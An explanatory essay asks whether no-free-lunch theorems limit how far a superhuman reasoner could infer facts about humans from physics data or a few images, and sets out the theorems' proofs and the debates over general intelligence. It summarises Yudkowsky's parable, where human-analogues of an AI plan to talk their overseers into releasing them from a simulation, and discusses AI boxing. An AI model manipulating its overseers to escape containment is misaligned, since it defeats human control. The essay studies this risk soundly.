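# Whether no-free-lunch theorems limit inference in a highly structured world

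## What is claimed about inferring human facts from little data?

A no-free-lunch theorem is a proof that all methods of learning or search perform equally well when their results are averaged, in a specified way, over all possible problems. David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, proved the best-known version for machine learning in 1996. Writers on artificial intelligence have argued since then over whether such proofs limit what a very capable reasoner could find out. Such a limit would matter, for example, to whether a reasoner far abler than any human could use only physics data, engineering drawings or a few images to work out facts about the people who produced them, such as how they think or what would persuade them.

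The question arises for systems that developers would deliberately keep away from human material, not for present-day language models, which are trained on text people wrote. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) urged more research on AI that does not model humans, partly because a good psychological model of people makes it easier to manipulate them. It also conceded that the separation would be incomplete. Asking a machine to design a city's transit system tells it something about passengers, and even an abstract puzzle contains a little information about its designer. The dispute is over how much a strong reasoner could infer from so little information.

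### The parable of the alien message

The boldest claim appears in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. It is set on an Earth where the average person would score 140 on our IQ scale. One night the stars begin to brighten and dim, one star per second, with a timing that makes sense only from Earth. People read the flickers as ones and zeros, which fill a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns with 32 bits in each cell. The 4,194,304 bits take about a month and a half to arrive, and then the stars stop flickering for ten years.

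Neighbouring cells resemble each other, so the grid looks like a picture. To guard against theories that merely fit the data, scientists show bright students only the first 32 rows and test the students' models on the other 224. Two theories remain. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space; in the other, it records the state of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by a fixed rule. The first 128 bits of the second grid are enough to decide between them, because they fit small movements in the five-dimensional space and nothing that the leading automaton theories predict. The third grid shows how speeds change, and physicists have to revise their laws of motion heavily. The fourth adds little, and the next three look much as expected. The first three grids total about 1.5 megabytes, roughly the size of one phone photograph, and from them the civilisation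 has worked out the outline of another universe's physics.

People in the story learn about the senders' psychology much later and from much more data. After millennia of further frames, they see that some of the objects have tentacles and are making signs, apparently to teach the word "rock". The lesson is clumsy, which suggests that the senders are not very bright. Evolutionary psychologists then reconstruct how such creatures could have evolved, guess at their minds, and plan how to talk them into letting humanity out of the simulation the senders are running. The humans stand for an AI and the aliens stand for us, with half a billion human years passing in three alien days.

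Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein was far from using his data efficiently. In the story's most disputed line, he claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. The pseudonymous blogger titotal examined this claim at length in 2023. Yudkowsky grants that a finite amount of data supports only a finite amount of inference, but he objects that people who hear "limit" imagine one near human performance. He points out that a supernova's power is also limited, yet a flame-retardant suit would not protect anyone from it.

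The story is weak evidence because its author decided both what the aliens would send and what the humans would deduce. One reader objected in the comments that the story's scientists can decode a foreign world only because they already have their own to compare it with. They know geometry, calculus and a theory of evolution before the first bit arrives. A machine that had seen only three frames would have none of that knowledge unless it had worked it out itself or its designers had built it in.

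### Hypotheses, bits and priors

Yudkowsky states the limits precisely, but understanding them requires some vocabulary. A hypothesis is a possible explanation of how the data came about. For example, someone who finds the street wet in the morning might consider two hypotheses, that rain fell or that a cleaning truck passed. The prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner gives to hypotheses before seeing the data, such as 30% for rain, 10% for the truck and 60% for neither.

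Bayesian updating revises a prior by multiplying each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 100%. If either rain or the truck would certainly wet the street, and nothing else would, the wet street leaves rain at 75% and the truck at 25%. Suppose the roofs of the parked cars are dry, which would happen on only 4% of rainy mornings but always after the truck. The truck then rises to about 89%. Both hypotheses are judged on the same data, so the result depends on how well each one predicted the data and how probable each was at the start.

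A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. In twenty questions, each well-chosen question halves the remaining possibilities, so twenty of them can single out one thing among about a million. Thirty-three would single out one person among the eight billion alive. Yudkowsky's first limit is that one more bit cannot be expected to remove more than half of the remaining probability. By that measure, a grid of four million bits is huge, and a shortage of bits would rarely stop a reasoner.

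His second limit is that a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version. Entropy measures how far a message can be compressed. It is the average number of bits one learns from an outcome, and for outcomes with probabilities *p* it equals the sum of −*p* log₂ *p*. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The daily weather in a desert town where the sun shines on 99 days out of 100 has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, because it is so predictable. If the days are independent, a year of these weather reports compresses to about 30 bits on average, while a year of daily coin tosses needs all 365.

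The third limit, which bears most directly on facts about people, is that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity with which it has no correlation across the worlds that the reasoner considers probable. Mutual information is the average number of bits one learns about one thing by observing another. It equals the entropy of the first thing minus the entropy that remains once one knows the second. A friend who watches a coin toss and reports it wrongly 11 times in 100 passes on about half a bit. Mutual information is often zero. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a 2023 essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives the example of a man with three siblings who says that the first is male and the second female, and asks about the third. No intelligence can guess the third sibling's sex with better than even odds, because the answer is not in the data.

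Even when data bear on a question, they fit many answers. A child who has learned the word "dog" from the family terrier will try it on the neighbour's poodle but not on everything she saw that morning, although both rules fit her evidence equally well. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well. Engineers build such biases into programs on purpose. For years, the standard image-recognition programs slid a small window across each picture so that shifting the picture by a few pixels would not change its classification.

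According to *Limitations*, a section of an online AI textbook, the most common bias is Ockham's razor, which is to choose the simplest hypothesis that fits. Kolmogorov complexity measures how simple an object is by the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that outputs it. Such a program is like a knitting pattern. "Repeat these four rows until the scarf is long enough" describes a striped scarf, but a scarf with a random colour in every stitch needs a pattern as long as the scarf. The length also depends on the language. With three switches *x*, *y* and *z*, the rule "an odd number of them are on" takes a long description in terms of the separate switches, but a single letter in a language that already has a name for it.

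A simplicity prior gives more probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions, usually by halving the probability for every extra bit of length. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10. The formula 2*n* + (*n*−1)(*n*−2)(*n*−3)(*n*−4) also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, but its next number is 34. Because this formula is longer than 2*n*, a simplicity prior gives it less probability before any of the numbers are seen.

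Solomonoff induction, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, carries this to the extreme. Given a record of the evenings on which a neighbour's porch light was on, the method takes every computer program that could have produced the record, from "always on" to rules of any intricacy, weights each by the simplicity prior, and combines their predictions for tomorrow evening. No real computer can do this, as there are infinitely many programs to run. Yudkowsky uses it as a standard of comparison. In his account, an ideal reasoner would simulate every universe with simple physics, keep those in which the stars flicker in the observed order, and look at what else is true in them. His civilisation of Einsteins falls far short of this ideal.

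### Hume's problem and the objection

All of these methods extend a pattern from observed cases to unobserved ones. The Scottish philosopher David Hume asked in 1739–40 what justifies doing this. A person who expects bread to nourish her tomorrow because it always has assumes that the future will resemble the past. Her only grounds for the assumption are that it has held so far, but relying on those grounds already requires the assumption. Even after we have seen two things go together many times, Hume wrote, we have "no reason to draw any inference" about objects beyond our experience. The *Limitations* section quotes that sentence directly above its account of the no-free-lunch theorem, which in effect restates Hume's doubt in terms of an average.

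The steps from the theorem to a verdict on human facts, which make up the no-free-lunch objection, run as follows.

1. Sparse data do not state the facts about people, so a reasoner has to generalise from what it has observed to what it has not.
2. When one averages over every possible world, with equal weight on each, no method of generalising does better than any other, blind guessing included.
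3. A reasoner therefore has no general advantage to bring to the data, however clever or fast it is.
4. Without a general advantage it can only guess.
5. Conclusion: no reasoner can recover facts about humans from sparse data.

Premise 2 is a mathematical result. Byrnes (2022), in *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, illustrates it with a table that someone fills in secretly, rolling a die for each entry. Learning the first entry, or the first hundred, does not help a listener predict the next. A uniform prior describes the same situation, since it makes every possible way of filling in the table equally probable. The step from 3 to 4 is the problem, because a method with no advantage on average over all worlds can still have a large one in a particular world. Grigoryan's (2026) lecture notes, *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, list this confusion as a common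 misreading. Even if no algorithm is best everywhere, there may be a better one for the problem at hand.

Published arguments mostly apply the theorems to general intelligence and superintelligence, not to inferring human facts from little data. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, reports the argument that the theorems make fully general intelligence impossible and worries about it overblown. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist who writes the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, has used the slogan "no free lunch" to argue against superintelligence.

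The objection about human facts extends these arguments, and nobody seems to have published it in exactly this form. The nearest explicit use is a 2022 forum post, *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, which cites Byrnes to argue that random hardware errors can teach an isolated AI nothing about the outside world. That argument concerns noise, where the uniform prior is appropriate, and has little bearing on drawings or images that people made. The pseudonymous computer scientist makes a similar argument without the theorems, claiming that there are so many possible universes that three frames of an apple cannot single out ours.

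### The structured-world reply

The usual answer to the theorems, which AISafety.info gives in plain form, adapts easily to facts about people.

1. The no-free-lunch theorems concern an average over all possible worlds, nearly all of which are noise.
2. Our world is one case, and it has regularities.
3. A reasoner whose prior gives high probability to worlds of this kind (a matched prior) will do better than guessing here, at the price of doing worse in worlds without those regularities.
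4. The reasoner only has to succeed here.
5. Conclusion: the theorems do not prevent a reasoner from inferring facts about humans from sparse data.

Premise 3 has mathematical support in at least one setting. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, a 2011 paper, replaces the uniform prior with one based on Kolmogorov complexity and shows that a free lunch then exists, meaning that some learners do better than others on average. Byrnes illustrates the practical version with an imagined AI that prints brilliant original scientific papers in every field every few minutes. This would not violate any theorem, because doing science in this universe is very different from predicting the next roll of a die.

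The harder requirement in premise 3 is that the reasoner already has a matched prior. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* accepts that the right inductive bias would let a system learn gravity quickly, but counts that bias as built-in knowledge, which "has to come from somewhere". On that view, the parable's Einsteins learn quickly because their ancestors slowly acquired the knowledge that is now built into them.

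Even a perfect match between prior and world would leave some questions open, because the reply only removes one obstacle to inference. Yudkowsky's third limit remains, and it most restricts inference about contingent facts, those that could have been otherwise under the same laws of nature. For example, the British drive on the left and the French on the right, though the same physics holds in both countries. A reasoner that knew every law of nature could not tell which country did which unless its data contained something correlated with the answer, such as an engineering drawing of a British car with the steering wheel on the right.

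## What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove?

The proof behind premise 2 of the objection is short enough to give in full. It concerns supervised learning, in which a program (the learner) receives examples with the right answers attached and then must answer new cases. Schaffer's *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (1994) gives one version and cites earlier work by Wolpert, who published his own proof in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). Researchers have since also used the name "no free lunch" for results about search and about worst cases, which rest on other assumptions and rule out different things.

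### Filling in the blanks

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. Whether a bowl is tasty depends only on its kind. A learner that has tried six of the kinds has to predict the other two.

Suppose the learner has never had a bowl that was both dull and smelly. Of the six kinds it has tried, the three hot ones were tasty and the three cold ones were not. One hot kind and one cold kind remain. Each could be tasty or not, so there are four possibilities, all of which fit the six tastings. The table shows how many of the two untried kinds each of three learners would predict correctly in each case. The first learner adopts the rule that fits the tastings best, "hot bowls are tasty". The second adopts the rule that fits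 worst, "cold bowls are tasty", which was wrong all six times. The third calls every bowl tasty.

| Truth about the two untried kinds | Best-fitting rule | Worst-fitting rule | Always "tasty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are tasty | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the hot one is tasty | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the cold one is tasty | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Neither is tasty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total out of 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All three average 50%, and so would any other learner. Suppose there are *N* possible inputs, each with the answer yes or no, and the learner has seen *n* of them. There are 2^(*N*−*n*) ways to fill in the remaining answers. For any unseen input, we can pair each completion with the one that differs from it only at that input. The learner has seen the same examples in both, so it makes the same prediction at that input, which is right in one completion and wrong in the other. It is therefore right there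 in exactly half of the completions. The same pairing works for every unseen input and for every set of answers the learner might have seen, so its accuracy on unseen inputs, averaged over all 2^*N* possible functions, is 50%. With ten possible answers instead of two, it would be 10%.

The counting shows that all learners have the same distribution of scores, as well as the same average. Every learner gets both untried bowls right in one completion, one right in two, and neither right in one. Learners differ only in which completions give them the good and bad results. Wolpert's own example is cross-validation, a routine way of choosing among methods. One holds back some of the examples, lets each method learn from the rest, and keeps the method that best predicts the examples held back. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the method that predicts them worst. Loosely speaking, Wolpert showed that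 anti-cross-validation does better on unseen cases for as many possible truths as cross-validation does. This sounds absurd because our experience of cross-validation comes from a world in which the examples held back usually resemble the cases that come later.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also give a version that unfolds over time, which is closer to Hume's bread example. Each morning the learner guesses whether today's oats will be tasty, based only on previous mornings. Three mornings allow eight possible histories. A learner needs a guess for the first morning and for each of the six possible records it could have on the later two, which makes seven yes/no choices and 128 possible learners. Each learner is right on all three mornings in one history, on two mornings in three histories, on one morning in another three, and on none in the remaining one. By this count, a learner that expects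 tomorrow to be like today does no better than one that always expects a change.

### The conditions on the average

The theorem measures accuracy only on inputs the learner has not seen, which Wolpert calls off-training-set error. If the test also included the six kinds of oatmeal already tried, a learner that remembered its tastings would average seven right out of eight, while one that contradicted them all would average one. Most work in learning theory does count repeated cases. Learning theorists prove that learners can generalise to "new" data without assumptions about the truth, which seems to contradict the theorem. Toussaint, in *The Bayesian Search Game*, traces the apparent contradiction to this difference in what is counted. The learning theorists' new data come from the same source as the old and may repeat them, and when the inputs are finite in number and the examples plentiful,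 most new cases are repeats. A reasoner with physics data and a question about human psychology cannot count on repeats, so Wolpert's measure is the fairer one for the no-free-lunch objection.

The theorem also depends on how predictions are scored. It holds when a prediction is simply right or wrong, but Wolpert (1995) points out that it fails for some other scores, such as the squared distance between the guess and the truth. Suppose the answer is a whole number from 0 to 10, with all eleven equally likely. Always guessing 5 gives an average squared distance of 10, and always guessing 10 gives 35. Guessing 5 does better without any learning, because its advantage comes entirely from the scoring rule.

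Wolpert and Schaffer proved their results for a more general case than the table, in which the same kind of bowl may be tasty on some days and not on others. The truth is then a probability for each kind, and the average is over all possible values of those probabilities. The answer is again 50%, however common or rare each input is. Wolpert (2021) spells out one remaining restriction in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, which is that the answers in the training examples may depend only on the truth about the inputs in those examples. If a cook labelled the hot bowls according to how the cold ones had turned out, the labels would give information about bowls the learner had never tried, and the pairing argument would fail.

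The theorems depend mainly on giving every function equal weight. Wolpert denies that this weighting is a claim about the universe. He regards the uniform average as a tool for comparing learners, and a similar result holds when one averages over all priors instead of all functions.

### Searching instead of predicting

A second theorem concerns search, where the task is to find a good option among many by trying them out. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered a finite set of options, each with an unknown value, and methods that choose the next option in the light of the values found so far. They proved that any two methods have the same average performance over all possible assignments of values, after the same number of tries. In symbols,

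Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*),

where *a* and *b* are the methods, *m* is the number of different options tried, *d* is the record of values found in order, and both sums run over every function *f* that assigns values to options.

Suppose a drilling company has eight sites, each of which either has oil or is dry, and can afford three wells. There are 256 possible maps of the sites. Take any record of three results, such as dry, oil, dry. The company's method fixes the first site to drill, the second given the first result, and the third given the first two results. The record therefore determines which three sites the company drills and what lies under them, but leaves the other five free, so exactly 2⁵ = 32 maps produce it. This number is the same for every record and every method, so any score that depends only on the record has the same average over all 256 maps,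 whichever method the company uses.

Wolpert and Macready note that hill climbing, a search that keeps moving to a better neighbouring option, does not beat hill descending at finding the highest point when results are averaged over all functions. This surprised people who design such methods, since one would expect hill climbing to do better. Equal averages still allow one method to win narrowly on many functions and lose heavily on a few.

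The theorem leaves out computing time and counts a repeated try only once. Wolpert and Macready chose this way of counting because many practical methods keep no record of what they have tried. *Beyond No Free Lunch*, a 2009 paper on realistic search methods, shows that the equality between methods fails once repeats count. If exactly one of the eight sites has oil, a driller who keeps notes needs 4.5 wells on average to find it, while one who picks a site at random each time needs eight. Igel and Toussaint give a general formula in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. With *N* options, *k* of them good, any method without repeats needs (*N* + 1)/(*k* + 1) tries on average to find a good one. That gives 4.5 for the driller who keeps notes, and about half a million for a single good option among a million.

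### When a smaller set of problems will do

Nobody has to solve all possible problems, so it matters whether the search theorem still holds when the average runs over a smaller family of functions. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that, with equal weight on each function in the family, all search methods that never try the same option twice perform equally on average if and only if the family is closed under permutation. A family is closed under permutation if reshuffling which option has which value, for any function in the family, always gives a function that is also in the family.

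The eight maps with exactly one oil site form a closed family, because renumbering the sites only moves the oil to another site. Now suppose a geologist has established that the oil is under one of the four northern sites. Four maps remain, and swapping a northern site with a southern one can produce a map that is not among them. Methods are no longer equal, since drilling the north first takes 2.5 wells on average and drilling the south first takes 6.5.

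Closed families are extremely rare. Igel and Toussaint count them in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, and their argument can be applied to the drilling maps. Reshuffling can turn one map into another exactly when both have the same number of oil sites. The 256 maps therefore fall into nine groups, from no oil sites to eight, with 1, 8, 28, 56, 70, 56, 28, 8 and 1 members. A closed family contains all or none of each group, so there are 2⁹ − 1 = 511 non-empty closed families. There are 2²⁵⁶ − 1, or roughly 10⁷⁷, non-empty families in total, so one picked at random has about a 4 in 10⁷⁵ chance of being closed. With *r* possible values instead of two, the number of groups is the binomial coefficient "*N* + *r* − 1 choose *N*", and closed families become even rarer as *N* and *r* grow.

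On its own, the count is a weak argument that the theorem is irrelevant, because it gives every family of problems the same weight, a step that critics of the no-free-lunch objection dislike. The problems people meet could belong to one of the 511 closed families. Igel and Toussaint raised this worry and answered it with a second result. If the options have neighbours, as drilling sites do, and the values of neighbours always differ by less than the gap between the richest site and the poorest, the family cannot be closed, because some reshuffling would put the richest site next to the poorest. This is better evidence than the count because it rests on a property that one can check in a particular field of problems.

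### The worst case

A theorem in *Understanding Machine Learning*, a widely used textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, is also called "no free lunch", although it does not state that learners are equal. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata 2026) gives a computer-checked proof. The theorem applies to any learner that answers yes/no questions and has been trained on fewer examples than half the number of possible inputs. For any such learner, there is some world in which a perfect rule exists, yet the learner has at least a one-in-seven chance of having an error rate above one in eight. With thirty yes/no features there are about a billion possible inputs, so the theorem still applies to a learner trained on 500 million examples.

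The proof shows that a learner's average error over many possible worlds is high, so its error must be high in at least one of them. If the learner gets *m* examples, the proof takes 2*m* equally likely inputs and tosses a fair coin for the answer to each. The examples cover at most half of these inputs, so a test question falls on an unseen input at least half the time, and there the learner is wrong half the time. Its average error over all possible coin results is therefore at least 1/4, so at least one set of coin results, the bad world, must give an expected error of at least 1/4. If *p* is the probability that the error in the bad world exceeds 1/8, the expected error there is at most *p* + (1 − *p*)/8. Since the expected error is at least 1/4, *p* must be at least 1/7.

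In this argument, one first fixes the learner and then looks for a world that defeats it. Sutherland (2024) stresses in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch* that this world depends on both the learner and the number of examples. A different learner, with the right answers for that world built in, would make no mistakes there. The theorem is also compatible with a learner that does very well in nearly every world anyone cares about. The Bactra Review's *Truth from Trash* describes a similar version of the search theorem that replaces the average with an adversary, and prefers it as equivalent or even stronger.

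Sutherland's version of the theorem also shows how an assumption about the truth weakens the limit on learning. Suppose the right rule belongs to some known set of rules. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the set is the largest number of inputs on which its rules can produce every combination of yes and no. Sutherland proves the same bound, an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, for up to half as many examples as the VC dimension. If every function on *N* inputs is allowed, the dimension is *N*, and the result is essentially the textbook theorem. At the other extreme are rules of the form "everyone above a certain height bumps their head on this door frame". These rules can give either answer for one person, but no cutoff makes a shorter person bump and a taller one pass, so the dimension is one. Half of one is less than a single example, so the theorem doesn't limit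 learning the height of the door from examples.

### What makes the seen cases useless

All these proofs use the same ingredient, answers that are tossed like coins, and Toussaint turned it into an exact condition. Let each function have some probability, not necessarily the same for all. The probabilities factorise if the values at different points are independent and identically distributed, meaning that every point has the same chances for each value and that knowing some values does not change the chances for the others. For two points this reads

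P(*f*(*x*₁) = *y*₁ and *f*(*x*₂) = *y*₂) = *h*(*y*₁) · *h*(*y*₂),

where *h* gives the chances at any single point, and the same holds for larger numbers of points. Toussaint proved that the probabilities factorise if and only if every search method without repeats sees the same thing, a stream of independent draws from *h*.

One direction is quick to prove. If the values are independent and identically distributed, the next value has distribution *h* whatever the method has found so far and wherever it looks next, so no method has an advantage. For the other direction, suppose the condition fails. If two points have different distributions, the first value's distribution depends on where a method begins. Otherwise, some values are dependent, so the results are no longer a stream of independent draws. *No Free Lunch*, a set of lecture slides (Toussaint 2024), restates the condition in the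 previous section's terms as zero mutual information between the values at any two points. Toussaint calls the theorem "almost trivial" and considers interpreting it the hard part.

Toussaint treats this condition as equivalent to closure under permutation, which is slightly too strong. In the family with exactly one oil site, the values are linked, since a dry first well raises the chance of oil at each of the other sites from 1/8 to 1/7. Yet the family is closed, and every method that never drills the same site twice still needs 4.5 wells on average. Because the chance rises equally at all the remaining sites, the link gives no hint about where to drill next. It does help with prediction. Once one well has struck oil, a person who predicts that every other site is dry will always be right, and a person who predicts oil will always be wrong. So search methods can all perform equally in a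 family where prediction methods perform very unequally, and working out facts about people is prediction.

Some predictors can do better than others even when sites are independent. If each site has a 30% chance of oil regardless of the others, always predicting "dry" will be right 70% of the time and always predicting "oil" 30%. But independence does guarantee that results from the drilled sites don't help predict the others, so no learner can improve on the best guess it could have made at the start. For yes/no questions, all learners do equally well after every possible set of examples only when the answers behave like independent tosses of a fair coin, which is the uniform prior. A modest link between sites is enough to make some learners better than others. If neighbouring sites match 60% of the time, a learner that copies the result from next door will be right 60% of the time.

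Except for the worst-case theorem, the theorems above concern finite sets of inputs, and whether they extend to a continuum is disputed. If temperatures at every instant in a continuous stretch of time were independent, the temperature could differ by any amount between two instants, however close they were. Toussaint reports an argument by Auger and Teytaud that no properly defined probability distribution over functions behaves like this, in which case the theorem would not hold for continuous problems. He thinks the main point still holds, because if values at well-separated points share no information, no method can use some of them to predict the others.

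| Theorem | What it assumes | What it concludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Finitely many inputs; predictions scored right or wrong, on unseen inputs only; equal weight on every possible function | Every learner has the same average accuracy, 50% for yes/no questions | How learners compare when some functions are more probable than others |
| Search | Finitely many options; no credit or penalty for repeats or computing time; equal weight on every possible function | Every method has the same average performance after the same number of tries | How methods compare on any particular problem |
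| Search within a family | As for search, but with equal weight only on the functions in the family | All methods are equal if and only if the family is closed under permutation | Whether the problems people face form such a family |
| Worst case | Yes/no questions; fewer training examples than half the number of inputs | For each learner, some world has a perfect rule and still gives the learner an error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 | Whether the actual world is a bad one for a given learner |
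| Factorisation | Any probabilities over functions; no repeats | Every method sees the same stream of independent draws if and only if values at different points are independent and identically distributed | How strongly values are linked in the actual world, and which learners could use the links |

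## Do the theorems apply to a world that is not random?

The theorems that give every possible problem equal weight do not determine how methods compare when some worlds are more probable than others. Several scientists have still used them to draw conclusions about real minds. They were writing about general intelligence, but their arguments, like the no-free-lunch objection, depend on inferring something about this world from an average over all problems.

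### The case for a limit

François Chollet, who created the Keras deep-learning library, argued in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that general intelligence does not exist. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI slightly better than people at designing AI builds a better one, and so on until machines far surpass us. Chollet wrote that we know "for a fact" from the no-free-lunch theorem that there is no general intelligence, because no method beats chance across all possible problems. He held that humans are specialised in being human, as octopuses are in being octopuses, and asked whether a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. On this view, improving a brain without changing its body and surroundings achieves as little as speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory. Yudkowsky answered the essay almost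 line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

Chollet gave a more careful version in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he grants that the theorem assumes a uniform distribution over problems and that the problems of our universe do not fit it. He still considers human intelligence highly specialised, but now bases this on evidence about people. They are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but at finding the longest route they do worse than a simple program that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They pack flat shapes well, solid ones less well, and four-dimensional ones hardly at all. This evidence is better than the theorem because it concerns actual minds. However, it describes the limits of human brains, and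 Chollet allows that engineers may build systems that generalise better than people do.

Erik Hoel's essay in The Intrinsic Perspective relies even less on the theorem. He acknowledges that it covers all possibilities without weighting them by how likely they are to exist, and proposes a looser "No Free Lunch principle", in which any gain in one ability brings some loss in another. His analogy is a superorganism that tolerates more heat than the bacteria of deep-sea vents and hunts better than a pack of orcas. Evolution cannot make such a creature, even though we can define it. Likewise, he argues, no single brain could play perfect Go, tell funny stories, factor huge numbers and plan world domination.

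Hoel's evidence about machines dates from July 2017, when he wrote the essay. He cites a study of game-playing programs, none of which did well across a whole range of simple computer games, and the difficulty of getting a neural network trained on one task to do another. In a later note, he concedes that individual agents now do very well across multiple tasks, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible. By 2026 a single language model could write software, prove theorems and draft contracts. Some researchers were claiming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities, had already arrived. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, blame such claims on confusion about the term.

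Even if Hoel's principle is true, it may leave much room for improvement. A lorry designer has to trade speed against load, yet a modern lorry is faster and carries more than a horse and cart. Trade-offs only become unavoidable near the limit of what is possible, and one reader of the essay commented that humans, who beat lizards at a huge variety of problems, could be a long way from that limit. The principle also favours specialists, and a specialist in working out facts about people would be enough to undermine the no-free-lunch objection.

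Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, use the theorem to argue against any definition of AGI that covers every computable task. They also argue that a system has finite energy, so if it spreads that energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero. A system that concentrates on a finite set of tasks will therefore do better.

The resource argument assumes that every task needs its own share of energy, but a child who has learned to read does not have to learn again for each book. There is some evidence that machines can reuse abilities too. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), by Micah Goldblum and colleagues, reports that networks designed for images have a bias toward simple patterns that also helps with very different data, such as tables. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves want systems that can learn to outperform people at any important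 human task and do useful things people cannot. Someone could accept their whole argument and still expect such a system to be very good at inferring facts about people.

### General or universal

In December 2025 LeCun dismissed the concept of general intelligence on a podcast, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, publicly disagreed. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* (2025), Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from, but he considers brains general because, in theory, they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems,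 and feel general because they cannot perceive their blind spots.

Both sides accept the theorem and agree that finite minds specialise. They disagree mainly about whether humans should be called "general". Hassabis's claim is of little relevance to learning from sparse data, because it holds only for a learner with enough data.

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, defines an agent's universal intelligence as its score across all computable environments, with more weight given to simpler ones. Legg and Hutter discuss the objection that the no-free-lunch theorem makes such intelligence impossible. The theorem does not apply directly to their score because the weights are unequal, but they allow that a more general theorem might limit how high an agent could score.

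Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, formalizes the case for a limit. He concludes that a system can be generally intelligent only relative to a stated task distribution and resource budget, and that a tiny change in the distribution can make it lose that status. The first conclusion is compatible with the structured-world reply, which is only about success on the problems of this world. The second is a more serious warning, because a reasoner that does well on physics problems might do badly on questions about people.

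### A universe with regularities

Yudkowsky's answer to Chollet begins with a coin that may be biased to any degree. Laplace's rule of succession is a formula for predicting the next toss. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a probability of

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

A forecaster who starts with a uniform prior over the coin's bias gives heads a 50% chance before the first toss, 5/6 after four heads in a row, and about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. With a uniform prior over all sequences, the forecast is still 50% after a thousand heads in a row.

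One way to compare the forecasters is to count the bits needed to record the results using each one's forecasts. If a coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, Laplace's rule needs about 1,005 bits and the uniform prior 1,000. If it lands heads 900 times, Laplace's rule needs about 474 bits and the uniform prior still needs 1,000. Allowing for a bias therefore adds about five bits when there is none and saves more than 500 when the bias is strong, which is what Yudkowsky means when he says that the lunch may not be free but is not very expensive either.

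The coin example also shows what "more general" can mean. A forecaster who always says 73% does well with only one kind of coin. Laplace's rule does well with any fixed bias, but if the tosses repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, it only settles on a one-third chance of heads. A person would notice the pattern. Solomonoff induction would find any pattern that a short enough program can produce. Each of these forecasters does well in a broader range of worlds than the one before, though none does well in all of them. Yudkowsky points out that humans can work on the Moon, though evolution never prepared them to live there, because induction works there too. They would be helpless in a universe where the next electron's charge was unrelated to the last one's.

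*No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, on Arbital, an explanatory website to which Yudkowsky contributed, gives the general form of the structured-world reply. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the reply beyond physics, counting Go, computer games and mathematics as worlds whose regularities an intelligence can use.

In theory, some worlds would defeat such a reasoner. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* mentions sequences of bits on which Solomonoff induction does worse than chance forever. One of its readers explains how to build such a sequence against a given predictor by choosing, at every step, the bit the predictor considers less likely.

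The philosopher Gordon Belot's *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) distinguishes no-free-lunch results that depend on how we weight the possible situations from absolute results, which need no weights. People who argue that our world is structured can answer the first kind by rejecting equal weights. Absolute results, such as the textbook's worst-case theorem, would limit a real reasoner only if our world were among those where it fails. There is no obvious reason to expect nature to produce such a world for a particular learner, although people who want to keep facts from a machine might make it fail on purpose.

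### The same argument would rule out people

According to the Arbital page, using a no-free-lunch theorem to show that machine intelligence is impossible proves too much, because the same argument would also rule out human intelligence. A human brain is a physical system too, yet people learn, predict and invent. Yudkowsky similarly asks Chollet why his premises do not also show that humans cannot be much more capable than chimpanzees.

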